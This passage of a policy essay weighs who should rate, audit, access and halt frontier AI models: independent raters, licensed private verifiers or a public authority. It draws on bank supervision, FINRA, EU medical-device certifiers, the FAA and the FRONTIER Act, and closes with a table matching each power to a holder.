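| After a bad finding | The examiner's agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers | METR can publish it |
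| Publication | The bank's rating is secret | METR can publish, subject to narrow redactions |

Bank regulators rate every bank from 1 to 5, and a bad rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums or block a merger. Regulators keep the ratings confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, publishes its grades, but they have no legal consequences.

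Bank examiners' record suggests that access and authority are not enough. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's main regulator had about 65 examiners inside the bank, a team over ten times the size of METR's. The bank still lost about $6 billion on trades that a Senate inquiry said the regulator had failed to investigate properly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found.

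An AI inspectorate would need rules about when it must act, as well as permission to act. For example, a law could require it to publish its reasons within a week if it declines to halt a model after a verifier's warning.

### Can a private body lawfully stop a release?

A developer could sign a contract that lets an outside body block its releases. This would probably be lawful, but the developer could refuse to renew the contract, or break it and pay damages. Only government can grant the power to halt releases without the developer's consent, and the US Constitution limits its ability to give that power to a private body.

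In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working conditions for the rest. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private people whose interests could conflict with those of the companies they bound. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a public commission decided them. In 2025, the Court allowed a private company to help run a telecommunications fund because the Federal Communications Commission still made the final decisions.

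The closest case to a private halt power concerns FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, so a review afterward might have come too late. A verifier that could block an AI release immediately would probably face the same objection, and so might the penalties that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because its verifier can only refer the matter.

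The US limits don't apply in the EU, where private certifiers known as notified bodies decide whether many medical devices can go on sale. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. A private body can therefore hold this power, but it needs enough money or insurance to pay damages.

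When government takes something valuable from a company, it also owes the company notice, a chance to answer, and an unbiased decision-maker. A volunteer panel whose members have campaigned for AI regulation can legitimately publish grades, but if those grades automatically blocked a release, the developer could reasonably complain that the reviewers were biased. The panel would then also have to disclose each reviewer's reasoning, which the Future of Life Institute now keeps confidential.

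#### Defamation and liability

A rater without legal powers can still be sued. Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a 1970 review of its loudspeakers, and the case lasted until 1984, when Bose lost in the Supreme Court. US law protects raters well, because a prominent company usually has to show that the rater knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Opinions that can't be proved false get even stronger protection, which probably covers a grade such as "D+ for existential safety". But "the company never tested this model" is a factual claim, so the rater needs evidence for it. The risk is greater in England, where the defendant generally has to prove that such a claim is true.

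If a verifier has the legal power to halt or approve deployment, a mistaken halt could cost a developer millions of dollars, and victims could sue over a mistaken approval. Private verifiers might therefore avoid the riskiest developers. US government agencies have much more protection from lawsuits. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that crash victims' families and an airline could not sue the government over the FAA's allegedly negligent certification of aircraft. A public inspectorate can make decisions without fear of bankruptcy, but people harmed by its mistakes may get no compensation.

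### Would a rater with power still be candid?

Evaluators have already had to negotiate how candid they can be in return for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October, weeks after publicly endorsing the evaluators' independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that the report described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. The companies also considered having their own staff watch the evaluators work.

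A legal right of access would remove this pressure but add others. A licensed verifier depends on government for its licence, so it might hesitate to criticise that government for ignoring a warning. A rater whose F could shut down a product would need lawyers to check every sentence, and might give a D instead. Such pressures can even lead to ratings being kept secret, as bank ratings are.

It is probably more useful to give raters influence over an authority than to give them its powers. The UK already does this for consumer groups. Which?, a charity best known for rating products, can make a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to harm consumers, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days. An AI law could let qualified rating bodies demand an investigation in the same way. Raters could still speak bluntly, and the authority would have to explain any decision not to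 act.

### Capture, competence, cost and borders

Every arrangement is vulnerable to capture, in which those supervising an industry start to serve its interests. Lilian Edwards warned that this could happen to embedded evaluators, and also told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Private verifiers may want to please their clients, and companies can influence governments too. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, according to a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast. A government may also misuse its powers for political reasons, as critics of the June directive against Anthropic feared.

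The FRONTIER Act partly addresses both dangers. It requires an annual federal report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. It also allows federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency procedure. An official could still use export controls to restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector will develop the technology needed to supervise AI, but the UK AI Security Institute is good evidence that a government can at least hire capable testers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that governments bring unique strengths, including deep expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Private evaluators cannot easily match this, because much of the relevant intelligence is secret. However, a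 few strong testing teams are not enough to inspect a whole industry, and the MAX case shows the danger of an authority that is too small for the work it supervises. The most realistic division is for private specialists to do most of the testing while government employs enough experts to repeat some of it.

Smaller developers worry about cost and delay. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, describes a hypothetical system with only three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for each, where the shortage works like a ban. Established developers could survive the wait more easily than a new rival. The bill's supporters can reply that only the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier, and not until a year after a verifier with spare capacity gets its licence.

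Developers in the tier below would still need an annual audit. But they spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so even a $600,000 audit would cost less than 0.2% of their average annual AI spending. Delay is the more serious objection. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks audits alone are not enough, but a public inspectorate could also have a backlog.

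Independent raters have the widest reach, because they can use public evidence to grade a company in any country. Hadfield and Clark think that private regulators could also work globally by getting a licence in each country, and that governments could accept the results of tests done elsewhere. Accepting those results would save developers from repeating tests, but it would also spread mistakes. Many countries had relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and some insisted on their own reviews before letting it fly again. It is also hard to imagine China giving an American verifier free access to DeepSeek's internal records, or the US giving a Chinese verifier free access to OpenAI's.

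### Which arrangement suits which power?

| Power | Best holder | Why | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing grades | An independent rater | It can criticise developers, verifiers and governments without risking a licence | Critics of publicity doubt that grades change releases; optimists think developers will compete for them |
| Access | Licensed auditors and public officials, both under statute | Developers could not exclude a critical auditor or ignore its questions | Developers fear leaks to rivals; some evaluators may get franker answers by invitation |
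| Audit | Private auditors that the authority assigns and rechecks | Expertise is scarce, and the authority needs enough of its own to spot bad work | The FRONTIER Act lets developers retain their own verifier; Gottheimer wants government to do the review |
| Halt | A public authority, subject to quick review by a court | It can compel a developer that refuses, and must answer for its decision | Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose penalties; critics of the June directive fear political misuse |
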